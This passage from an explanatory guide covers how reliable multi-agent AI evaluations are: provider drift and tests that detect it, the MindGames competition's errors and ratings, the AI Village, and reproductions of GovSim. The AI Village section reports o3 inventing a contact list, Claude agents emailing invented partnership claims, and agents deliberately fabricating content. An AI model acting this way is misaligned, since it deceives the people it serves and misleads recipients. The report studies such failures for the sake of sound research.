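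Service limits can also look like model behaviour. When Zhang, Chu and Krishnan ran more than four copies of Claude Code at once, Anthropic's service began rejecting requests, and their parser recorded the error messages as decisions not to respond. On two Moltbook communities, 82% of attempts were such errors. They noticed the problem and reran the agent more slowly.

### One set of weights, many hosts

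Anyone with the hardware can serve an open-weight model, and dozens of companies sell access to the popular ones. Each company chooses its own serving engine, number format and limits. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts also offer different context lengths, which could matter a great deal for agents with long histories.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model. Scores on HumanEval+, a programming test, ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%. This 5.7-point range may be mostly noise. If each score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the ten-run coding study, the best and worst of 19 identical services would differ by about 5.5 points on average. *Token Arena* gives two figures for the gap on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, 9.5 and 12.5 points, and attributes the gap to faster versions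 of the model that store numbers in eight bits.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports gaps of tens of points between hosts of the same model on harder tasks, and smaller gaps on easier tasks. Prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8, but their correlation with accuracy was only 0.05, so more expensive hosts were not reliably more accurate.

Changing only the engine can change a model's score substantially. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a small reasoning model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, varied by 16.6 points depending on the engine. This was the extreme case, but 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark left the ranking of the models unchanged. Some of the differences came from default settings that a user could correct, and others from rounding in faster calculations. Few readers of published work could trace such a gap to the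 engine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* cites a survey in which only about 36% of the papers that ran models locally and released no code named the engine.

### Detecting a change from outside

An outsider can't inspect a commercial model's weights, but can test whether its replies still follow the same distribution. A single changed reply shows nothing, since replies vary anyway. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a cheap test for customers of relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The same procedure can compare one service at two dates:

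1. Write a few probe prompts with a small set of possible answers, such as "pick a number from this list". Models have stable and distinctive preferences in such choices. The team used five probes.
2. Collect a reference sample from a trusted source with fixed settings, and count the answers. The team collected 1,000 replies per probe and gave unreadable replies their own category.
3. Later, send the same probes with the same settings to the service under test. The team used 50 replies per probe, or 250 requests.
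4. For each probe, compare the two sets of counts with a chi-squared test.
5. Combine the five results into one *p*-value and report a change if it is 0.05 or less.

The chi-squared statistic is the sum of (*O* − *E*)² / *E* over every answer category in both samples, where *O* is the observed count and *E* is the count expected if both samples came from the same distribution. Suppose the reference sample for one probe contains 600 sevens, 300 threes and 100 other answers, and the later sample contains 20, 20 and 10. Pooling the samples gives expected counts of 29.5, 15.2 and 5.2 for the later one. The statistic is 9.33, which for three categories gives *p* = 0.009.

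To combine the probes, Miao and colleagues average a transformed value of each *p* and convert the average back:

*T* = average of tan[π(0.5 − *p*)], and combined *p* = 0.5 − arctan(*T*) / π

A very small *p* dominates this average, so one revealing probe can outweigh several uninformative ones. If the other four probes in the example each have *p* = 0.5, they add nothing to the sum, and the combined *p* is 0.047, just low enough to report a change.

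The nominal false-alarm rate is 5%. For four models the team examined closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. Each check cost $0.003 to $0.048, and building the reference cost $0.06 to $0.96. The accuracy figure is a poor measure of false alarms because it averages 15 cases with a substituted model and only one with the right model. A test with an 8% false-alarm rate could still reach 99.5%. Daily checks at a 5% rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so it is worth repeating the check before believing an alarm.

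The test can't identify the cause of a change. Adding a neutral system prompt or slightly changing the temperature often triggered it, although the model was the same. Accusing a Claude reseller of swapping models on that basis would be unfair, but an evaluator needs to know about changed settings too. A dishonest relay could also evade the test by recognising the probes and sending only those to the right model.

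Miao and colleagues tested the replacement of whole models, which is easier to detect than a small update. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for small changes using prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, the model can return either token for such a prompt, and a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie. They find these prompts by sending many short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They then sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference and three times at every later check.

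In laboratory tests, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The team then monitored 53 live services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

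This method needs the lowest temperature setting, which the newest version of Anthropic's interface rejects and Google has deprecated, so it can't run as designed on some of the models that evaluators most want to monitor. For services that return token probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes using the probabilities for a single output token to detect changes.

### What each remedy leaves uncovered

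Using a specific version name prevents the unexpected model changes that happen when a company points an alias to a different model. It does not prevent serving faults or changes in a product such as Claude Code, and it stops working when the company retires or redirects the name.

Of these remedies, only archiving open weights still works after a provider retires a model. Evaluators also have to save the inference engine, its version and its settings, because changing the engine alone moved one model's score by 16.6 points. They can't archive the weights of closed models, which many community evaluations test.

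Probes can reveal with little effort that a model has changed, but the change may not affect the behavior being studied. For example, a model that now answers "three" more often than "seven" may cooperate exactly as often as before. To check for relevant changes, evaluators can use sentinel tasks, a few tasks of the same kind as the experiment that they repeat unchanged alongside every new set of runs. If the sentinel scores change, the new results may not be comparable with the old ones.

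Sentinel tasks cost more than probes and are much less sensitive. If half the variation in cooperation is between games, as in the earlier example, ten sentinel games at each date would reliably detect only changes of about 45 percentage points or more. A larger set soon becomes expensive. DailyBench, a 2025 project that regularly reran a standard benchmark on five commercial services, stopped after 40 days because of the cost, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Sentinels can also miss a change that affects only other tasks. For example, a test on r/buildapc would have missed most of the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

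Alternating between conditions within an experiment gives some protection against a model changing partway through, without requiring extra runs. If Ana wants to compare two prompts, she can switch between them after each game instead of finishing all the games with one before starting the other. A change in the model halfway through would then affect about the same number of games with each prompt.

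## Open competitions and live experiments with many agents

In an open competition, an agent's opponents come from other teams, so its score can change when another team enters or leaves, even if its own model, harness and prompts stay the same. Chance has an even greater effect on public experiments that run for months.

### The MindGames competition

The MindGames competition took place at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. According to *MINDGAMES*, a paper by organizers and entrants, 944 agents played 29,571 games. The organizers published the logs, including every observation and move.

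Agents played four text games. One was the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma that Ana and Ben used. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among several fields, and whoever wins more fields takes the round. In Codenames, two teams of two compete, and one member of each team gives one-word clues to lead their teammate to secret words. In Secret Mafia, two of the six players are secretly Mafia and remove a player each night, and everyone votes each day to remove a suspect. The Efficient division admitted only open-weight models with under 9 billion parameters, and the Unlimited division admitted anything.

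From July to October 2025, teams could enter and revise agents on an open ladder. The organizers added agents of their own to keep games going, and some entrants inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak ones. For the final stage, in October and November, the organizers froze the submissions, reset the ratings and required at least 30 games per agent (50 in Secret Mafia). The organizers ran the Efficient agents themselves, while Unlimited agents played through the live server.

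### How TrueSkill updates a rating

A win rate gives as much credit for beating a weak opponent as for beating a strong one. The organizers therefore used TrueSkill, a rating system that, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) notes, began as a way to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill describes an agent's skill by a bell curve with a mean μ, the current estimate, and a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty. Every agent started with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3. After a two-player game with a winner *w* and a loser *l*, the means change as follows:

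- *c*² = 2β² + σ_w² + σ_l², and *t* = (μ_w − μ_l) / *c*
- winner's new mean = μ_w + (σ_w² / *c*) × *v*(*t*)
- loser's new mean = μ_l − (σ_l² / *c*) × *v*(*t*)

Here β measures how much a player's performance varies from game to game, and is usually set to 25/6. The function *v*(*t*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *t* divided by the area under the curve to the left of *t*, and it is large when the result is surprising.

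If a new agent beats an experienced one with μ = 35 and σ = 1, the new agent's μ rises by about 10 points. The loser's μ falls by only 0.15 because its rating was already fairly certain. If the new agent instead beats an experienced agent with μ = 15, it gains only 2 points. Each game also reduces σ, so later results change the rating less.

### Invalid moves and the agents that outlast them

Many games contained invalid moves, and each game had its own rule for handling them. The table gives the percentage of games with at least one recorded error.

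| Game | Ladder | Final stage | Consequence of an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codenames | 85.4 | 38.6 | An illegal clue loses the game |
| Secret Mafia | 77.9 | 50.3 | Two invalid votes in a row remove the player |
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5 | 8.5 | Two invalid moves in a row lose the game |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0 | The program enters "cooperate" |

The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma is partly due to this default move, so it does not show that agents always followed the format. An agent that kept giving invalid answers would have appeared to cooperate every round, and an opponent that defected would have earned 5 points each time. The original text is in the logs, so anyone can still count the invalid answers.

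In Secret Mafia, errors can decide the game. The Mafia win once they equal or outnumber the other players. They start as two against four, so if the program removes one of the four for invalid votes and the Mafia remove another at night, they win without having to deceive anyone. Games that ended early because of errors lasted under three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game.

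RLGaming's agent, which won the Efficient division, made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while other players made errors in 129. In 61 games, another player's errors led to a forfeit. The organizers call this an "error-survival confound" and interpret the Secret Mafia ranking mainly as a measure of robustness to other agents' failures.

That interpretation fits the bottom of the ranking better than the top. The fifth-placed agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games and won 14%. But the top four agents each had faulty opponents in about 99% of their games, and other players' forfeits affected 43% to 48% of them, so none of the four had much more help than the others. The third-placed agent made no errors and still won only 46% of its games, against 73% for the winner. The winner was probably better at something, but with so many disrupted games, the ranking can't show whether that was deception,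 deduction or exploiting other agents' mistakes.

In Colonel Blotto, which the organizers consider one of the two cleanest games, one agent appears to have won almost entirely through forfeits. The team Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games in the Efficient division, and the organizers' counts for individual agents imply that 71 of those forfeits were against one opponent, Corleone. Corleone won 73 of its 183 games, so it won only two of the 112 that ended without a forfeit. The organizers suggest treating a ranking as a measure of robustness if more than 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure comes before the halfway point. Only 8.5% of Colonel Blotto games contain errors, so their test would not identify this case.

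*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder rule for Werewolf, a similar game with eight players. After repeated unreadable replies, an agent loses its turn, which the rules always allow, but stays in the game. The paper also uses about 31,000 games to estimate a separate skill for each role. Separate estimates would have helped in Secret Mafia, where agents won more often as Mafia, so their results depended partly on which role they were assigned. Skipped turns can still hide errors, as a default "cooperate" does, unless the evaluator reports how often each model lost a turn.

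### Memory and structure, with and without training

Several teams tested additions to their agents' harnesses before the final. RLGaming built its Efficient agent for Secret Mafia on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and compared four versions.

| Version | Games won |
|---|---|
| Basic | 21.7% |
| Improved prompt | 25.0% |
| Improved prompt, plus memory and written guesses about roles | 16.7% |
| The same, after training on a larger model's games | 45.0% |

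Tungsten, another team that used Qwen3-8B, also found that its agent did worse when it could carry notes from one turn to the next. The organizers conclude that such additions often hurt performance if the model has not been trained to use them.

The evidence of harm is weak. RLGaming's percentages are all consistent with each version having played 60 games. If so, the drop from 25.0% to 16.7% is only five games and could easily be chance, while the rise to 45.0% is unlikely to be. RLGaming also lists no version with training but without memory, so memory may not have helped the trained agent.

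Some teams with stronger models improved their results without any training. Phoebus used one GPT-5-mini agent to assess the situation and another to choose the action. Its win rate was 70.0%, compared with 15.0% for a single agent with minimal prompts. In the Unlimited division, RLGaming raised GPT-5-nano's win rate from 52% to 78% by adding a summary of the game, explicit beliefs and goals, and rules of thumb from earlier games. The teams ran these tests separately, so the percentages cannot be compared across teams. Small models do not always do worse with added structure. In Fan and colleagues' coding experiment, a written plan helped the smallest model most.

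Training also let a small model compete with much larger ones. In2AI trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and won the Unlimited division's contest covering the other three games, ahead of an agent that used GPT-5. The margin, 38.0 to 37.1, was well within the uncertainty of the ratings. In2AI had also entered at least ten versions, which gave it more chances of a lucky result.

### Why a rating depends on who else plays

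Even with no invalid moves, a rating depends on the pool of opponents. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, as could happen in Colonel Blotto, where every way of dividing the troops loses to some other. A then wins only 30% of its games against C, and its overall win rate depends on the mix:

- against three Bs and one C: (3 × 70% + 30%) / 4 = 60%
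- against one B and three Cs: (70% + 3 × 30%) / 4 = 40%

A plays the same way in both pools, but it looks better than its opponents in the first and worse in the second. The two results differ by about 140 points on the Elo scale used in chess. More games would make each result more precise but would not bring them closer together.

Three agents can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each agent wins half its games and all three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even match between any two of them. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) points out that both Elo and TrueSkill assume a single order from best to worst, so neither can represent such a cycle.

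Ratings from separate pools are not comparable. In Secret Mafia, CerebrAI's agent won 82% of its games and had a rating of 7.8, while RLGaming's Efficient agent won 73% and had a rating of 27.2. The two agents played in different divisions, against different opponents.

In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) instead had ten models play 22 games in every role and meet each other about equally often. This makes the comparison fair among those ten, but adding an eleventh could still change their order. The choice of games matters too, since Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three of them.

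The problem may be smaller in a large and varied pool. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 23 models on ten games and later added 16 more models. They held the average rating of 15 unchanged entries fixed so that the new models would not shift the whole scale. None of the 15 moved by more than one place relative to the others. Plomecka and colleagues caution that every rating depends on the models and games included, and that their overall ranking assumes each model has a single strength across all ten games.

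### A frozen set of opponents

The MindGames organizers released a reference pool, a frozen set of opponents for testing new agents. It contains four agents for Secret Mafia and three for the other games, all from the Efficient division. The organizers chose highly ranked agents that caused few errors, although one gave illegal clues in a quarter of its Codenames games.

A new agent plays 198 games: 30 of Colonel Blotto, 36 each of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames, and 96 of Secret Mafia. The schedule rotates opponents, seats and roles, and only the new agent's rating changes. Two agents tested this way would face the same mix of opponents, even a year apart.

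The frozen pool is still only one of many possible mixes of opponents. If it contained three Bs and one C, A would win about 60% of its games every time, but that rate would poorly predict A's results against C. The number of games is also small. With 30 games of Colonel Blotto, the margin of error is 18 percentage points either way, so two agents with true win rates of 60% and 40% could easily end up in the wrong order or too close to rank.

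Secret Mafia needs six players, so one of the four reference agents plays twice in each game. That leaves five distinct agents, while the organizers recommend at least 15 for stable ratings. They describe the result as a local estimate and advise reporting the error counts before the rating. The reference agents' own ratings come from the final stage and reflect its forfeits.

The schedule's fixed seeds determine seats, roles and the order of games, but the agents' replies can still vary between runs. The pool will also become outdated. All its members are small models from 2025, and if today's strongest models beat them nearly every time, results against the pool won't show which of the strongest models is best.

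Developers can also tune an agent to beat a frozen pool of opponents. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) improved its agents using feedback from games against its full pool, and acknowledges that its scores therefore don't measure play against unseen opponents. A second pool, hidden during development, would help detect such tuning.

### AI Village: one long public run

The AI Village, run by the nonprofit AI Digest, has nearly the opposite design. It is one continuous run with no fixed rules of play. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory that carries over from day to day, and all the agents share a group chat. Every one to four weeks, the organizers set a new open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews 16 goals and 19 models from April to December, a period in which the conditions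 changed.

| Period in 2025 | Agents | Hours per weekday | Could the public join the chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 4 | 2 | Yes, until midway through a merchandise contest |
| July–September | 7 | 3 | No |
| October–December | 10 | 4–5 | No |

AI Digest keeps a public log of when models join or leave and when the hours change. Readers can use the log to trace these changes, but not to separate their effects.

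During the run, agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park, with people helping them in the chat. Later, without that help, one agent gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. Agents also failed in ways that a short test would probably not have revealed. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents went along with it, and the group lost more than eight hours. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. These episodes support the argument, reported in Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, for studying groups of agents in long, realistic settings.

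In September 2025, the organizers asked the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects within two weeks. The fullest account is AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The agents planned to test how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They designed 18 conditions and calculated that they needed 126 participants, but got only 39 responses. When one agent exported the data, the conditions were missing. The survey had collected the last digit of each person's birth year to assign conditions, but the agents had never built the assignment step, so they could not make the planned comparison. Tekofsky also reports 39 responses and notes that the design lacked a control condition.

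This episode shows that a group of agents can recruit dozens of people for an experiment but fail to include the experiment itself. It doesn't show how often that would happen, because the agents made only one attempt and it was not fully autonomous. A staff member told them to stop planning and start, paid for a larger survey account, and pointed out that they were promising confidentiality they couldn't provide.

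If a behavior occurs in the only run, its true frequency could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of such runs, at 95% confidence. Extending the run does little to narrow this range, because what happens on one day affects the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded interface errors in its memory and then treated later misclicks as bugs too. The Village has only one instance of each model, so Tekofsky can't tell whether a fresh copy would have developed the same habit. Ten separate villages with the same goals and agents would be more informative, but if the behavior occurred in three of them, the range would still be 7% to 65%.

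Counting incidents within the run does not give a reliable rate either. AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about 0.06% of the summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. The figure depends on which models and goals were in the Village, and a few agents could account for most of the cases. Tekofsky also reports false claims made without a stated intention, which the count excludes.

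Repeating a goal later does not isolate the effect of newer models. In 2026, the agents again tried to raise money for charity and collected less than the year before, according to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026). One of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), counted $115 from three supporters partway through. But this time people could not join the chat, and the organizers suspect that an AI-run fundraiser had lost some of its novelty. The lower total is therefore weak evidence about the models' ability to raise money.

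Even when each model is run separately, a single run per model cannot show whether a difference comes from the model or from chance. Fortune (2026) reports on five 15-day simulated societies run by the company Emergence AI, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. Claude's society had no crime, while Grok's had 183 crimes and died out within four days. The models may really differ that much, or an early accident may have escalated in that one run.

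Observations from a live run are more useful as ideas for experiments than as findings. In a contest to play the most video games, agents in AI Digest's AI Village announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher. AI Digest then repeated the goal without sharing in the chat, and the agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first. The test was small, but it allowed a comparison between two conditions, which the original run alone could not provide.

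### Moltbook and unrecorded human influence

Moltbook, a social network for agents, was the source of some of the posts in the previous section's study of version changes. Researchers who study it do not choose the participants or their instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that each agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some people also got around the check meant to keep humans out. If many agents express the same belief, researchers can't tell from the posts alone whether the models share a tendency or the owners wrote similar instructions. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that the accounts it studied were non-human, and limits its findings to text that looks agent-written.

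*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looks for human influence in the timing of posts. Agents run on a regular schedule, but a person can tell one to post at any moment. The paper divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average, and values above 1.0 suggest human intervention. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores about 1.3. This measure can reveal a person who prompts an agent by hand, but it would miss an owner who writes an opinion into the agent's files and lets it post on schedule.

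In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on the site, which by then hosted over two million agents. They planted posts with tasks ranging from difficult reasoning problems to counting in sequence, so they could control the tasks but not who answered. The agents did worse together than leading models alone, and even most posts with simple tasks received no reply.

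## The same evaluation run by different teams

Anyone with the code and a modest budget can repeat a closed simulation, but the AI Village's 2025 run is unrepeatable. In 2025 and 2026, several small teams reran published multi-agent tests. Government institutes also tested models jointly, with more people and money. The small teams mostly reproduced the original headline results, but several disagreed with the original explanations.

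### GovSim and its two claims

GovSim is a simulation in which five agents share a resource that they can use up. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced it with three scenarios that use the same arithmetic. In the fishery scenario, the agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each month goes like this:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
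2. The program carries out all the catches at once and announces them.
3. The agents discuss the results.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and the game ends.

A group survives if the lake's fish stock lasts 12 months. When the lake is full, five agents can catch 10 tons each without shrinking the stock, since the remaining 50 tons double to 100.

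Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times per scenario at temperature 0, with all the agents in a group using the same model. The best model, GPT-4o, survived in 8 of its 15 runs, while most models never did. The team concluded that only the most powerful models can sustain the resource. They also reported that agents survived four months longer on average with a prompt based on "universalization", in which an agent considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

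### What the reproduction confirmed

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the experiment with eight of the original models. The published setup files did not work until Curvo's team contacted the original team, which fixed them. With about 70 hours of computing time, Curvo's team tested only the fishery and ran each condition three times.

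GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every run, and the other six models collapsed within two months. The universalization prompt kept three of those six alive for the full year and gave a fourth almost six extra months, but it didn't help the two Llama 2 models. Both original claims therefore held for these models.

GPT-4o's survival rate was 100% in the reproduction and 53% in the original, but the original figure pools all three scenarios, and models did best in the fishery. Three runs are also too few to estimate a survival rate reliably. A model that survives 53% of the time would survive all three about 15% of the time.

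The reproduction's catch figures are less reliable. A lake that collapses by the second month can yield at most 30 tons per agent. Curvo and colleagues report an average of 30 tons for Llama-2-7B with a spread of 17, so at least one run must have exceeded that maximum. The program may have recorded what the agents asked for instead of what they received. The survival results don't depend on these figures.

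### Why the universalization prompt worked

The universalization prompt includes a specific number and a warning that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than that. An agent could therefore do well by copying the number, without any moral reasoning. Repeating the experiment with the same prompt can't show whether an agent reasoned morally or copied the number.

Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried other prompts and concluded that most of the benefit came from the number. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that explicit limits helped older models a lot, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. The four-month gain is real, but it is weak evidence that a moral principle makes agents cooperate.

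The claim that only the largest models can sustain the resource is also no longer true. Silverio et al. found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to reason, could sustain it, and van Erven et al. found that reasoning models outperformed general models of similar size. These results don't contradict the 2024 measurements, which covered no such models.

### Mixed groups, rubbish and Japanese

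Curvo and colleagues also changed the configuration, so this part of their paper is a replication. They first mixed strong models with GPT-4o-mini, which on its own empties the lake in the first month.

| Group | Survival rate | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.0 |
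| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 3.7 |

The paper promises five runs for each new experiment, but its account of the second group describes only three.

In one published conversation, GPT-4o-mini has caught 20 tons and the four DeepSeek agents 10 each. A DeepSeek agent proposes a limit of 10 tons, and GPT-4o-mini agrees. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can influence weaker ones through communication. That is plausible, but the experiment has no control. Groups of only GPT-4o-mini agents never reach a second harvest, so it is unclear whether the model would have cut its catch anyway after seeing the lake's fish stock shrink.

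The agreed limit was also too high. The first catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which doubles to 80. If each agent then takes 10 tons, the stock falls to 60 the next month and 20 the month after, and the lake is empty in month four. The GPT-4-turbo groups lasted 3.7 months on average, which roughly matches this calculation if they kept to 10 tons each. The DeepSeek agents reduced their catch further when the lake ran low. For the strong agents, recalculating the limit may therefore have mattered as much as persuading the weak one.

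The second new setting reverses the problem. Rubbish builds up in a shared house, and the agents must spend effort removing it before the house becomes unlivable. The paper describes this as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet 8 of 11 models survived every run, compared with 3 of the same 11 in the fishery. GPT-4o-mini survived for twelve months instead of one. Curvo and colleagues suggest the cause is loss aversion, the tendency to care more about avoiding losses than making gains. A simpler possibility is that some models tend to name large numbers, which would empty the lake but keep the house clean.

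Translating the fishery instructions into Japanese hardly changed survival, and the team reports no significant effect of language. But survival had little room to change, because DeepSeek-V3 already survived the full year and GPT-4o-mini already failed in the first month. DeepSeek-V3's catch, however, fell from 119 to 86 tons per agent, while GPT-4o's rose from 71 to 87. The paper gives no spread for the Japanese runs, so it is hard to tell whether these changes are due to chance.

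### A negotiation test that one agent can pass alone

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated a test in which six agents negotiate over a sports complex. Each agent has its own secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal passes if at least five agents, including two with a veto, reach their minimum. The lead agent proposes the final deal, and the program casts every agent's vote.

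The original experiment compared prompts with different reasoning steps, but the public code did not include those prompts, so the team had to infer them. They also used GPT-4o Mini instead of GPT-4. This part was a replication, despite the paper's title.

Groups reached a deal in 3 of 10 games with no reasoning steps, 7 of 10 with all the steps, and 8 of 10 with the best selection of steps. García and colleagues say these results agree with the original finding that leaving out certain steps helps. But the best selection beat the full set by only one game, and even the gap between 3 and 8 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

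Their more important result came from a new control in which the lead agent proposed a deal alone, without exchanging messages. It could use names such as "Environmental League" and the descriptions of the issues to guess the other parties' preferences. In many scenarios it did about as well as the full group, so a high score is weak evidence of negotiating skill. In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, another team repeated the benchmark on additional models and added measures of negotiation quality.

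### A human experiment repeated with models

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study in which hundreds of people had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. It replaced the people with agents and kept the network, payoffs and rules. Levels of cooperation differed markedly across nine open-weight models.

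The team then studied the model closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4. On a regular grid, its agents cooperated in 29% of rounds and people in 37%, and in both cases cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But people varied far more than the agents did, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points against 7. The similar average is not independent evidence that models behave like people, because the team chose this model for that similarity. The agents' lower variation is more informative, and it also appeared in the second-closest model.

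### Three institutes and one school mathematics test

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes this pilot, which used question-and-answer tests rather than agent tests.

On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American team's run and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's.

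The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how each program extracted the answer from a reply and how many tokens it allowed. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2% and the British score was 94.8%.

Nobody could have found this cause from the scores alone or from a description of the prompts. Ana and Ben could settle much of their disagreement the same way if both kept their logs.

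On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, though neither included examples. The British team gave basic instructions, and the model scored 73.3. The American team asked for reasoning and tuned detailed instructions to the test, and the model scored 82.7. The scores differ because the prompts gave the model different amounts of help, so there was no bug to fix.

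### Varying the settings of an agent test

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint exercise, which moved on to agents. In its cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models, which the report calls E and F. Each task was a puzzle in which the agent had to find a hidden string. Of these tasks, 79 came from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones came from Cybench. After a common baseline with ten attempts per task, the teams divided the variations among themselves.

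| Setting | Baseline | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 |
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Prompt | Standard | Extra reasoning instructions; step-by-step reasoning with an example |
| Tools | Bash and Python | No bash; no Python |

They analysed the results with a hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together and treats tasks as members of a benchmark. In outline:

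log-odds of success = average + benchmark + task + model + prompt + tools + token limit + temperature + (model × temperature)

The last term allows temperature to affect the two models differently.

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Changes to prompts and tools had no significant effect, and higher temperatures hurt only Model E's performance. The large benchmark effect is unsurprising because the institutes picked one benchmark that was much harder than the other. With the standard prompt, the models solved 57% to 68% of Intercode tasks and 8% to 11% of Cybench tasks. Two benchmarks of similar difficulty would have made the other settings look more important by comparison.

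### What the null results can support

The raw scores reported alongside the hierarchical analysis are less reassuring. On Intercode, extra reasoning instructions lowered Model E's score from 67.5% to 62.0%, and the step-by-step prompt lowered Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8%. Based on the published variation between attempts, each drop is more than twice its standard error, so both may well be real on these tasks.

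The hierarchical model can miss such drops because it estimates one effect per prompt across both language models and both benchmarks. It includes a term that lets the effect of temperature differ between language models, but no such term for prompts or tools. On Cybench, the agents solved only about one task in ten, so no prompt could lower the score much.

The tool test was also milder than it sounds, because the teams removed the Python tool but left Python installed, and agents ran it from the command line. The agents kept most of their score, so success rates alone would suggest that the tool hardly mattered, but token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

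These results are consistent with the large effects in other experiments. Changing a persona's format or the harness affected some models strongly and others only slightly or in the opposite direction, so a test with only two models can easily miss the sensitive ones. The institutes also tried only two new prompts, both asking for more reasoning, and Seah and colleagues warn that their intervals remain wide.

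### Temperature, token budgets and attempts

Model E's score on Intercode fell by about 39% in relative terms as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F's score changed little, probably because two other settings kept it from choosing very unlikely tokens even at high temperatures. One limited it to the 64 most likely tokens, and the other excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up 5% of the probability. Model E had neither limit.

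The report's list of key findings swaps the two models and says that Model F declined. UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the swap. The detailed results and the sampling settings both indicate that Model E declined. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and data leaks, South Korea's institute varied another model's temperature from 0 to 1.0 and found no significant change in how safely that model behaved.

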